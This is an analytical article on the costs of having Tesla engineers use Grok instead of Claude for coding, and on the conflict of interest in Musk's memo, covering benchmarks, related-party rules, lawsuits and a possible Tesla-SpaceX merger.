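Say that Grok costs *g* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p*, and Claude costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. A failed task costs a further *L*, mostly the time an engineer spends finding out that the code is wrong and fixing it. The expected cost of a task is then *g* + (1 − *p*)*L* with Grok and *c* + (1 − *q*)*L* with Claude. Claude is the cheaper choice when

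*L* > (*c* − *g*)/(*q* − *p*)

By Electrek's figures, Claude costs $1.44 more per task than Grok. On DeepSWE 1.1, Grok succeeds on 53 percent of tasks and Claude Fable 5 on 70 percent, so Claude fails 17 fewer times in every 100. Claude therefore saves money when a failure costs more than $1.44 ÷ 0.17, or about $8.50, which covers about five minutes of work by an engineer who costs the company $100 an hour. On these numbers Musk's argument looks very weak, because hardly anyone can read, reject and repair a bad change in five minutes.

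However, this calculation takes its costs from one set of tasks and its success rates from another, DeepSWE, whose tasks were far more expensive. A copy of the DeepSWE leaderboard in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) gives an average cost per task of $21.63 for Fable 5 and $13.22 for Opus 4.8, but it predates Grok 4.5. If Grok cost about a fifth as much as Fable 5 there, as it did on the Coding Agent Index, it would have averaged around $4.56 per task, and the break-even would rise to $100, or an hour of the engineer's time.

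Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとGrok Build*, a comparison page from August, gives costs and scores from the same runs. Grok 4.5 scored 64 at $2.44 per task, and Fable 5 scored 67 at $11.69. The score is an average share of tasks passed, so it can be used in place of a success rate.

| Figures used | Extra cost of Fable 5 | Extra successes per 100 tasks | Fable 5 pays if a failure costs over | Time at $100 an hour |
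|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrek's costs, DeepSWE 1.1 success rates | $1.44 | 17 | $8.50 | 5 minutes |
| DeepSWE 1.1, with Grok's cost estimated | $17.07 | 17 | $100 | 1 hour |
| Coding Agent Index, August | $9.25 | 3 | $308 | 3 hours |

The $308 break-even is imprecise because the published scores are whole numbers, and rounding alone could put the true figure anywhere from about $230 to $460. The index also runs each model in its own developer's tool, which helps Grok, so the $100 estimate is probably the better guide for an engineer using Grok in another program. Both estimates are still at least ten times the $8.50 that comes from mixing sources.

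An engineer might take 10 to 30 minutes to discover that an agent's bug fix doesn't work and send it back, which costs $17 to $50. If that is roughly right, Musk's argument holds for the average coding task in July, as long as somebody notices the failures.

The case for Grok is stronger against Opus 4.8, which scored 62 at $7.72 per task at its highest setting. Grok was cheaper and slightly better on that index, so Opus 4.8 would not save money however expensive a failure was. On DeepSWE 1.1, Opus 4.8 beat Grok by six points. With the same rough estimate of Grok's cost, Opus 4.8 is cheaper overall on that benchmark if each failure costs more than about $145.

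Grok was also faster, averaging 15.5 minutes per task against 23.5 for Fable 5. If the engineer waits while the model works, the eight minutes saved are worth about $13, more than the $9.25 difference in price per attempt. Engineers who run several agents at once would gain much less.

Grok's advantage over Claude as a whole soon narrowed. By August, Anthropic had released Opus 5, which at medium effort matched Grok's score of 64 for $3.17, leaving Grok 23 percent cheaper. At high effort, Opus 5 scored 66 for $3.92, which would save money compared with Grok if a failure cost more than about $74.

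All of these costs cover only running the model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* states that its cost per task excludes infrastructure, engineering and supervision.

### Trying Grok first

An engineer doesn't have to pick one model for everything. Another policy is to give every task to Grok and pass its failures on to Claude. Suppose Claude can solve everything that Grok solves, so that the same tasks get done in the end, and each Grok failure wastes *w* dollars of somebody's time before Claude takes over. The average cost, leaving aside the tasks that defeat both models, is

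*g* + (1 − *p*)(*c* + *w*)

This is lower than the cost of going straight to Claude, *c*, when

*w* < (*pc* − *g*)/(1 − *p*)

With Electrek's costs and the 53 percent success rate, that comes to about $1.50, or less than a minute of the engineer's time. With the matched figures from August, it comes to $14, or a little over eight minutes, which is enough time to run some tests and glance at the result but not to carefully review a large change.

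The assumption about Claude slightly understates the benefit of trying Grok first. Grok outscored Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long projects, so it can probably finish some tasks that Claude can't. But a failed attempt by Grok can leave half-finished changes in the code, which someone has to remove before Claude starts.

### Easy tasks, automatic tests and hidden errors

The benchmarks behind these success rates leave out easy work, such as renaming a variable or writing a short script. Both models might succeed at these tasks 99 times in 100. Claude would then cost more without succeeding more often, so no realistic failure cost could justify the extra expense.

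This helps Musk's argument against Fable 5, but it also works against Grok, because if most of Tesla's tasks don't need a top model, many may not need Grok either. In Ruby on Rails's September test of 21 small programming tasks, GLM 5.3 Flash, a budget model from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved 83 percent at about five cents an attempt. Grok 4.6 solved the same share at fifteen times the cost. There was already a similar price gap within weeks of the memo. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Willison drew attention to, scored 50 on the Intelligence Index at about $0.028 per task, while Grok 4.5 scored a few points more at roughly eleven times the price.

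Automatic tests affect the calculation most, because they bring *w* close to zero. If a program can detect within seconds that Grok's fix doesn't work and start Claude automatically, trying Grok first costs about 43 percent less than using Fable 5 for everything on the August figures, and 45 percent less on Electrek's. The two sets of figures give similar results here, although they differ on almost everything else. Tesla would therefore save most in parts of its code with thorough tests, and least where a person has to judge the result by driving the car or watching a robot.

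Hidden errors weaken the case for the cheaper model. If a bad change passes the tests and the review, nobody hands it to Claude, and its cost comes later. Suppose one failure in 1,000 gets through and costs Tesla $1 million to fix. That adds $1,000 to the expected cost of every failure, more than three times the highest break-even in the table. These numbers are invented, and Tesla's checks on vehicle software may catch far more. But even a tiny chance of an expensive fault can outweigh any saving on tokens, as Playtech.ro warned.

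It is unclear whether Grok would hide more errors than Claude. Tests of how truthfully it reports its own work conflict with tests of how confidently it gives wrong answers, and neither kind is strong evidence about code that controls a car. The software engineer Osmani wrote that Grok 4.5 was worth using for "fast, cost-sensitive, lower-stakes work", which seems about right for July.

### Routing

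Routing means choosing the model before the work starts. A person can make the choice, or a program can make it by guessing from the request how hard the job will be. According to Playtech.ro, many organizations already send simple requests to fast, cheap models and reserve expensive ones for complex problems.

The August figures show the most that routing could save. A router that correctly predicted which tasks Grok would solve would send 64 percent of them to Grok and the rest to Fable 5. The average cost would be $5.77 a task, about half the $11.69 for Fable 5 alone. Trying Grok first on every task, and moving to Fable 5 when automatic tests catch a failure, costs $6.65. The perfect router saves only another 88 cents in tokens, which is what Grok's failed attempts cost on average per task. Where the tests are good, a router is therefore hardly better than trying the cheap model first,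 though it becomes valuable when failures take up people's time.

Randomly sending half the tasks to each model would cost about $7.07 and succeed about 65.5 percent of the time. A routing system is worth having only if it succeeds more often than random assignment at the same cost.

Real routers make mistakes of two kinds, and they don't cost the same. Giving Fable 5 a job that Grok could have done wastes $9.25. Giving Grok a job that it can't do wastes $2.44 plus the engineer's time. Rearranging the earlier inequality gives a rule for a single task: try Grok first if its chance of success is greater than

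(*g* + *w*)/(*c* + *w*)

| Time lost when Grok fails, at $100 an hour | Try Grok first if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| 12 minutes ($20) | 71% |
| 30 minutes ($50) | 85% |

An engineer can apply this without special software. Grok is worth trying on a bug with a reliable test even when it will probably fail, but on a change that takes half an hour to check, it is worth trying only if the engineer is fairly sure it will succeed. This is also a reasonable reading of "when possible" in Musk's memo, though no report suggests that Tesla gave its staff such a rule.

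The effort setting offers a similar choice within one model. In August, Opus 5 scored 59 at low effort for $2.30 per task and 67 at max effort for $8.94. Medium effort scored 64 for $3.17, so most of the improvement added little to the cost. Tesla could have cut a large part of its Claude bill without changing supplier by lowering the default effort setting. The exact saving depends on which settings its engineers were using, which isn't public.

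Musk later adopted routing for one of his own products, saying on October 7 that Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5 for some jobs. Opus 5.5's list price is two to three times that of xAI's own Grok 4.7, so unless xAI has negotiated a large discount, it has decided that the better model is sometimes worth paying a competitor for. Musk described the same rule to Tesla and SpaceX staff in his July 11 post. He gave no figures for how often Grok Bot would use Claude or what this would cost.

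### Running an open model on Tesla's own computers

Electrek proposed that Tesla could instead cut its bill by downloading an open model such as DeepSeek-V4 or GLM-5.2 and running it on hardware it already controls, without paying a supplier per token. Electrek estimated that such models were 90 to 95 percent as capable as the best ones.

That estimate is defensible for general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released shortly after Electrek's article, scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for Fable 5 at the time. The estimate is much too generous for coding, especially for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two models Electrek named. On DeepSWE 1.1, GLM-5.2 solved 44 percent of the tasks, compared with 70 percent for Fable 5 and 53 percent for Grok 4.5. On the August coding index, GLM-5.2 scored 43 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 33, compared with 64 for Grok. Artificial Analysis ran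 both models in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, so they might do somewhat better in other tools.

The best open models were roughly a generation behind. At the end of July, the data company Snorkel AI (2026) reported results from a test of senior-level engineering work. MiniMax M3 solved 21.1 percent of the tasks to the company's standard, and Kimi K3 solved 20.2 percent. Both beat Claude Opus 4.7 and cost much less, but neither reached the top eight.

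Electrek gave no hardware costs. As a rough illustration, assume that a server with eight AI chips costs $3 per chip per hour, including power, or about $210,000 for a full year. At $2.44 per task, that would buy about 86,000 tasks from Grok 4.5, or about 345 every working day. GLM-5.2 took 25 minutes per task on average, so the server would have to handle around 18 tasks at once through an eight-hour day to match that. A company with thousands of engineers could easily supply the work, and if the server can handle more than 18 tasks at once, Tesla's own model becomes cheaper per task than Grok. Chips that Tesla already owns aren't free either, because it could be using them to train its driving software.

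GLM-5.2 failed 21 more tasks in every 100 than Grok did. Even if GLM-5.2 cost nothing to run, Grok would be cheaper overall once a failure cost more than about $12 ($2.44 ÷ 0.21), or seven minutes of an engineer's time. Self-hosting would have reduced Tesla's AI bill in July but probably raised the total cost of its harder engineering work. It makes more sense for routine jobs, where the open models fail less often, and it would also keep confidential code inside the company.

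Tesla could also rent an open model from an outside host. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.25 per task in the August test, so running it in-house would save little more.

### Prices in December 2026

Anthropic has cut its prices since July, while xAI has kept its headline prices unchanged. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model at $8 for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and Grok 4.7 still costs $2 and $6, according to an October price check by Amplifying (2026), a website that compares AI models.

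| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | $2 | not given | $6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |

The biggest change is in the price of cached input, which fell from $1.00 per million tokens for Fable 5 in June to $0.20 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic made most of this cut before it changed its headline prices. An Anthropic rate card from around September lists Mythos 5.1, its restricted model, at the old $10 and $50 but with cached input at $0.25. xAI also cut its cached price, but more slowly. By late August, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5*, the official price page, listed cached input at $0.30, down from $0.50 at launch. Anthropic's most expensive model on general sale now costs less than Grok 4.5 for cached input, the kind of token that agents use most.

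Costs per task have changed even more. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Grok Build* gave these results on a new, harder version of the Coding Agent Index.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Tasks for $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 58 | $15.47 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 58 | $7.51 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | 53 | $2.89 | 69 |
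| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 48 | $2.49 | 80 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 42 | $15.35 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code, max | 39 | $0.58 | 345 |

Fable 5.2 beats Grok 4.7 at every setting listed and costs less than a fifth as much at medium effort, so no break-even calculation is needed. Someone who could accept a slightly lower score than Grok's could save money by choosing GLM-5.3-Flash, which costs about 1/26 as much as Grok.

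Grok was cheap in July because it used fewer tokens, but it has since lost that advantage. At extra high effort, Grok 4.7 used an average of 17.1 million tokens and 174 steps per task, while Fable 5.2 used 9.75 million tokens and 95 steps. The tasks are harder than in the summer, which explains some of the rise in Grok's cost from $2.44, but not the gap with Claude, which attempted the same tasks.

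Artificial Analysis lists Grok 4.7 at only one setting, and a lower setting might cost much less. Grok scored a point higher than Fable 5.2 at extra high effort on questions about existing code, so it may still suit engineers who mostly want a codebase explained. For writing and repairing code, the July memo's cost argument would now favor Claude.

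## Musk's interests on both sides of the decision

When a Tesla engineer moves a job from Claude to Grok, Anthropic stops earning money from that job. xAI starts earning money from it only if Tesla pays for Grok, and Tesla's filings don't show whether it does. Musk owns a large part of both Tesla and Grok's supplier, SpaceX, so he can gain from the switch through a lower bill at Tesla and higher sales at SpaceX.

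### What Musk gains when an engineer switches

Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an April 2026 amendment to its annual report, puts Musk's stake in the company at 20.3 percent at the end of 2025, including about 304 million shares he could acquire by exercising options. By October his stake was 19.8 percent, according to Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk's CEO role* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk says SpaceX-Tesla merger is 'a good idea'* (2026) reported that he owns just under half of SpaceX. But a special class of shares gave him 85.1 percent of the votes when SpaceX filed to go public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

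Suppose a week of an engineer's work costs Tesla *C* dollars on Claude and *P* dollars on Grok, with equally good results. If Musk's stakes are rounded to 20 percent of Tesla and 50 percent of SpaceX, his share of the two companies' gains is

0.2(*C* − *P*) + 0.5*P* = 0.2*C* + 0.3*P*

before SpaceX's cost of running the model. Tesla's other shareholders gain 0.8(*C* − *P*). Everyone benefits if Grok is cheaper, but the other shareholders want Tesla to pay as little as possible for it, while Musk is 30 cents better off for every extra dollar Tesla pays.

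| Price of Grok for work that costs $1,000 on Claude | Gain to Tesla's other shareholders | Musk's gain through Tesla | Musk's gain through SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $800 | $200 | $0 |
| $400 | $480 | $120 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $500 |

The quality of Grok's work creates a second conflict of interest. In the middle row, switching leaves Tesla worse off if Grok's mistakes cost it more than $600 in engineers' time, but Musk would still come out ahead until they cost $1,600, or about $1,100 if SpaceX spends half of its Grok revenue on running the model.

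The sums are small next to Musk's fortune, though. If 5,000 engineers each used $400 of Grok a week, Tesla would pay $104 million a year, or about half a percent of the $18.67 billion in revenue that SpaceX reported for 2025. I doubt Musk wrote the memo for that money. Having a well-known engineering company use Grok and provide feedback was probably worth more to xAI in the model's launch week.

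### Tesla's $2 billion investment

Tesla itself owns a small stake in SpaceX because it invested in xAI just before SpaceX bought xAI. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders had held a non-binding vote on investing in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favor and 916 million against, but the proposal failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, according to Storyboard18's *Tesla to invest $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI*. The board went ahead anyway, and on January 16, 2026, Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of preferred shares in xAI.

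SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, before Tesla had completed its purchase of xAI shares. The merger terms converted Tesla's right to those shares into a right to ordinary SpaceX shares, which Tesla took up on March 12. Tesla (2026) reported in its first-quarter accounts that the stake was less than 1 percent of SpaceX. So less than a cent of every dollar Tesla pays for Grok comes back to it through this investment.

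The investment came with a "framework agreement" for the two companies to evaluate possible AI collaborations. Staff use of Grok could fall under it, but the published descriptions don't mention that. Electrek pointed out that only weeks after Tesla invested, Musk admitted that xAI was "not built right".

### Whether Tesla pays for Grok

Most of the disclosed money between the companies goes to Tesla. These are the main amounts for 2025 from Tesla's April filing, which lists SpaceX, xAI and the social network X separately, although all three are now part of SpaceX.

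| Dealings in 2025 | Tesla's revenue | Tesla's expenses |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: mostly Megapack batteries sold to it | $430.1 million | $4.0 million |
| SpaceX: mostly vehicles sold to it | $143.3 million | $11.4 million |
| X: advertising | none listed | $3.3 million |
| Use of a SpaceX aircraft | none listed | $0.4 million |

Tesla therefore took in about $573 million from these companies and spent about $19 million with them. Electrek (2026) reported that SpaceX's filing gives a higher figure for xAI's purchases from Tesla, $506 million. The gap may come from timing, since a buyer and a seller can record the same delivery in different periods. The vehicles included $131 million of Cybertrucks, which Quartz (2026) reported SpaceX bought at the full suggested retail price.

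The terms of the battery sales are harder to judge. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX paid Tesla $87 million for Megapacks that cost Tesla $65 million, a gross margin of about 25 percent, compared with about 40 percent for Tesla's energy business as a whole. SpaceX may have received a discount that any customer of its size would get, and the energy business also sells other products. But the difference is large enough for a Tesla shareholder to ask about.

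These filings don't give a price for Grok or list it separately. Any payments for it in 2025 were presumably part of the $4.0 million Tesla spent under its "commercial, consulting and support agreements" with xAI. In the first two months of 2026 that spending was only $0.2 million, enough for about 12 engineers to each use $2,000 of AI a week. So before the spring, Tesla was either paying very little for Grok or using very little of it.

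Those figures stop well before the memo. In its first-quarter accounts, Tesla described all its dealings with SpaceX other than the Megapack sales as "immaterial", but for a company with $22.4 billion in quarterly revenue, immaterial dealings could be worth millions of dollars. Tesla's October filing also listed the 2025 amounts, according to Mint's *SpaceX and Tesla are joined at the hip*. Tesla has not disclosed what, if anything, it has paid for Grok since July.

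The companies quite possibly had no agreed price for the test versions. In its May prospectus, SpaceX described two larger joint projects with Tesla, Terafab and Macrohard, as in "very early stages", with no final agreement on money or on who would own the resulting technology. Companies that start a chip factory together without settling those terms might not charge each other for test versions either.

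### SpaceX also earns money from Claude

Anthropic is one of SpaceX's biggest customers, which complicates the idea that Musk was simply taking business from a rival. SpaceX disclosed in May that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month for computing power. By November the figure was about $3.1 billion a month, according to New York Times reporting summarized in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

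If 5,000 Tesla engineers each spent $1,000 a week on Claude, Tesla would pay Anthropic about $22 million a month, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic was paying SpaceX under the contract disclosed in May. Musk had little reason to want Anthropic in trouble, and he said in November that Anthropic was highly likely to keep renting from SpaceX.

Musk may have come to see renting out computers as the better business. In August he reportedly renamed a group chat for hundreds of SpaceX's AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He did not deny the report and called it "the obvious".

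Musk still has an interest in Tesla's choice of model. Anthropic presumably owes SpaceX its monthly rent whether or not Tesla's engineers use Claude, so SpaceX could win Tesla's business for Grok and still collect the rent.

### Electrek's charge and the replies to it

Electrek called the policy "the definition of self-dealing". It argued that Tesla, a listed company with its own shareholders, had limited its engineers' spending on AI tools but exempted Musk's own, then steered staff toward a product he admitted was worse. When Tesla first announced the limit, Electrek had accused Musk of cutting all of Tesla's AI spending except the part that "goes into the pockets of his other company".

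The conflict of interest is beyond dispute, since Musk's stakes are on the public record. The claim about pockets is weaker because it assumes Tesla was paying for the test versions. Electrek also attributes the exemption to Musk personally, but no report identifies who wrote the exemption.

Grok 4.5 was much cheaper than Claude in July, both per token and per task, so a chief executive with no stake in xAI could reasonably have sent the same memo. The price difference is a good answer to the charge that Musk was making Tesla overpay. But it doesn't explain the exemption, which Tesla settled on before Grok 4.5 had a public price, or why Musk named Grok when at least one OpenAI model had list prices as low or lower.

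A lower price is no reason to exempt a model from a spending limit, and exempting it weakens the incentive to save. If Tesla got the test versions free, the exemption had little point, because they would have added nothing to anyone's total unless Bottle Rocket recorded their use at a notional price. If Tesla was paying for them, it was letting staff spend without limit at its chief executive's other company while capping their other spending.

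The reported exemption covers only xAI's test versions, although Anthropic and OpenAI release them too. The best innocent explanation is that Tesla wanted its staff to test Grok. Tesla would benefit from a better Grok because it offers the model in some of its cars and owns a small part of the company that makes it. But exempting every supplier's test versions would have served Tesla's interest in testing new tools just as well, without favoring Musk.

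Tesla could also correctly reply that it never banned Claude, because employees could get approval to spend more than $200. But it required a manager's permission for heavy use of Claude and not for heavy use of a Grok beta.

Musk replied in a July 11 post that told staff to keep using other models if those performed better. Taken at face value, this answers Electrek's complaint that engineers could not choose on the merits. But he was describing his request to staff, and the post did not change the limit or the exemption.

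Electrek also accused Musk more broadly of "siphoning Tesla resources and talent toward xAI" for two years, and more evidence for this has emerged since July. Tesla's engineers spent time testing Grok and explaining its faults to xAI, a service companies normally pay for. Tesla did charge xAI for consulting and support, but it recorded only about $0.3 million in 2025 and $0.03 million in the first two months of 2026. At $100 an hour, the 2025 figure would cover 3,000 hours, or roughly one and a half full-time employees. According to a report that IBTimes UK could not verify, Tesla engineers who had been working on a project called Digital Optimus moved to improving Grok itself in September. If Tesla kept paying those engineers without reimbursement from xAI, that would be a more serious transfer of resources than anything in the July memo.

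### The rules on related-party transactions

A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and a person or business with power over it. Such deals are legal in the United States, where the rules mostly require disclosure and review by people with no stake in the outcome.

Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the federal disclosure rule, requires a listed company to report any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a large shareholder or a close relative of one has a direct or indirect material interest. The company must give the approximate amount. A series of similar payments counts as one transaction, so monthly bills add up. If Tesla pays for Grok, 12 employees who each used $200 of it a week would be enough to pass the threshold, at about $125,000 a year.

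Tesla has a written policy with the same threshold. Its audit committee must review and approve the transaction, considering how large the related person's interest is and whether the terms are at least as good for Tesla as those generally available from an unrelated company. In April the committee's members were board chair Robyn Denholm, Joe Gebbia, Jack Hartung and James Murdoch. Ira Ehrenpreis, who sits on Tesla's board and joined SpaceX's in February, was not a member.

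Tesla would probably pass the policy's test on terms if it paid xAI's public list price, because the test compares what Tesla pays for Grok with what other customers pay. But the test doesn't cover the complaint about the memo, which is that Tesla might have been better off buying Claude.

The exemption is even harder to fit into these rules because reviewers look at contracts and payments, and the exemption is an internal expense policy that makes future payments more likely. The audit committee could have approved a contract for Grok without hearing that Tesla was going to limit staff spending on Grok's competitors.

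Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in June 2024, so Texas law governs its internal affairs. Under that law, a contract between Tesla and a company in which a Tesla officer has a financial interest can stand if disinterested directors knew the important facts and approved it in good faith, or if it was fair to Tesla. Officers and directors also owe Tesla a duty of loyalty, which can apply to a decision even when there is no contract to review.

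That duty is difficult to enforce. Shareholders usually do it through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf and in which any damages go to the company. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) reported that Texas now lets companies restrict these suits. A law passed in May 2025 allows a listed company to set a minimum combined stake for the shareholders who sue, up to 3 percent of its shares, and Tesla adopted the full 3 percent the same month. That stake was worth about $45 billion in October 2026, when Tesla was valued at about $1.5 trillion. At the end of 2025, the only outside investors listed with more than 5 percent were the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock.

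A shareholder who meets the threshold then has to overcome a legal presumption that Tesla's leaders acted in good faith, and prove something like fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Showing only that the policy was unwise or benefited Musk would not be enough.

### The suits over the founding of xAI

About two years before the memo, between May 24 and June 13, 2024, Tesla shareholders filed three derivative suits in Delaware against Musk and other current and former directors. The plaintiffs included a Rhode Island public pension fund and an Ohio union's pension fund. They alleged that Musk had sold Tesla shares using inside information and had redirected Tesla's money and staff to xAI and X while the board did nothing to stop him, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026).

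The central question in the xAI claims is whether the head of a company that describes itself as an AI business may start another AI business while still running the first. SpaceX's charter already settles this question for its shareholders by letting Musk engage in businesses that compete with it, Fortune (2026) reported.

Delaware Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the suits on April 13, 2026, because Tesla's bylaws require shareholders to bring such cases in Texas. She did not decide whether the allegations were true. Tesla adopted that bylaw after the events in question, but she found that it applies retroactively (Jarvis, *Tesla Wins Chancery Suit Dismissal After Move To Texas*, 2026). "I will not second-guess Tesla stockholders' chosen forum," she wrote (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*, 2026).

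On May 13 the investors asked Delaware's Supreme Court to revive the cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). It is unclear whether that court had ruled by early December. A loss would force the investors to start again in Texas, where Tesla could argue that they don't own enough shares to sue.

The suits predate the memo by two years, so a ruling on them would not decide whether the memo was proper. But they allege the same kind of conduct, and if Tesla ever has to hand over documents, its records of who worked on Grok and who paid for it could become public.

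### What would decide the case

On the public evidence, Musk had a clear conflict of interest and Tesla had a rule that favored his other company. There is no evidence that Tesla overpaid for Grok, and in July a switch could well have saved it money. That does not amount to self-dealing in the legal sense, but no one has adequately explained the exemption.

A few facts would change this assessment considerably:

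- **What Tesla pays.** If Grok was free, Tesla's other shareholders lost little beyond their engineers' time. If Tesla paid more than a similar customer would have, the charge becomes much stronger.
- **Who wrote the exemption.** A finance manager who left out products without a price is in a different position from a chief executive who protected his own.
- **What the audit committee knew.** Informed approval by directors with no stake in SpaceX would be Tesla's best defense. They would have needed to see the exemption as well as any contract.
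- **What happened after July.** If Tesla was still steering engineers to Grok in late November, when Claude had become the cheaper choice for coding, the original justification no longer held.

Tesla must publish its related-party transactions for 2026 by the end of April 2027, within 120 days of the end of its financial year. The disclosure would show any large rise in Tesla's payments to xAI, even if the company again gives no separate figure for Grok.

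### The proposed merger

A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would remove much of the conflict. Musk confirmed on October 20, 2026, that the companies were considering one. The Los Angeles Times' *Behind Elon Musk’s plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) reported that he called it a good idea but said treating it as certain would be "overstating it". Each company has formed a special committee of independent directors to study a deal, and Musk is staying out of their discussions because he is, in his words, "a conflicted party".

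His absence from those discussions contrasts awkwardly with July, when he personally told Tesla's staff to use a SpaceX product. He had the same conflict of interest then, though the stakes were much lower.

Any merger of Tesla and SpaceX would need the support of investors holding at least half of all Tesla's shares, which is harder to get than half of the votes cast, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Wants to Merge Tesla, SpaceX* (2026). Musk controls the shareholder vote at SpaceX. In November, cash.ch's *Fusion SpaceX/Tesla wird womöglich schon im Dezember verkündet* relayed a Bloomberg report that the companies could announce a merger in December or wait until early 2027.

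At Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, Denholm, who leads Tesla's committee, told shareholders that the two committees were still working through "a number of complex issues" and might never reach a deal, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). Shareholders re-elected her and Musk as directors.

If the companies merge, money that Tesla's engineers spend on Grok will stay within one company, in which Musk will have a single stake. The price would then no longer give him a different interest from the other shareholders, though Tesla would still have to decide whether Grok was good enough for the work. Until the companies merge, Tesla's dealings with SpaceX also affect the terms of the merger. Anything Tesla gives xAI for less than it is worth, including its engineers' time, makes SpaceX look slightly more valuable and Tesla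 slightly less so while the committees are working out how much of the combined company each set of shareholders should get.
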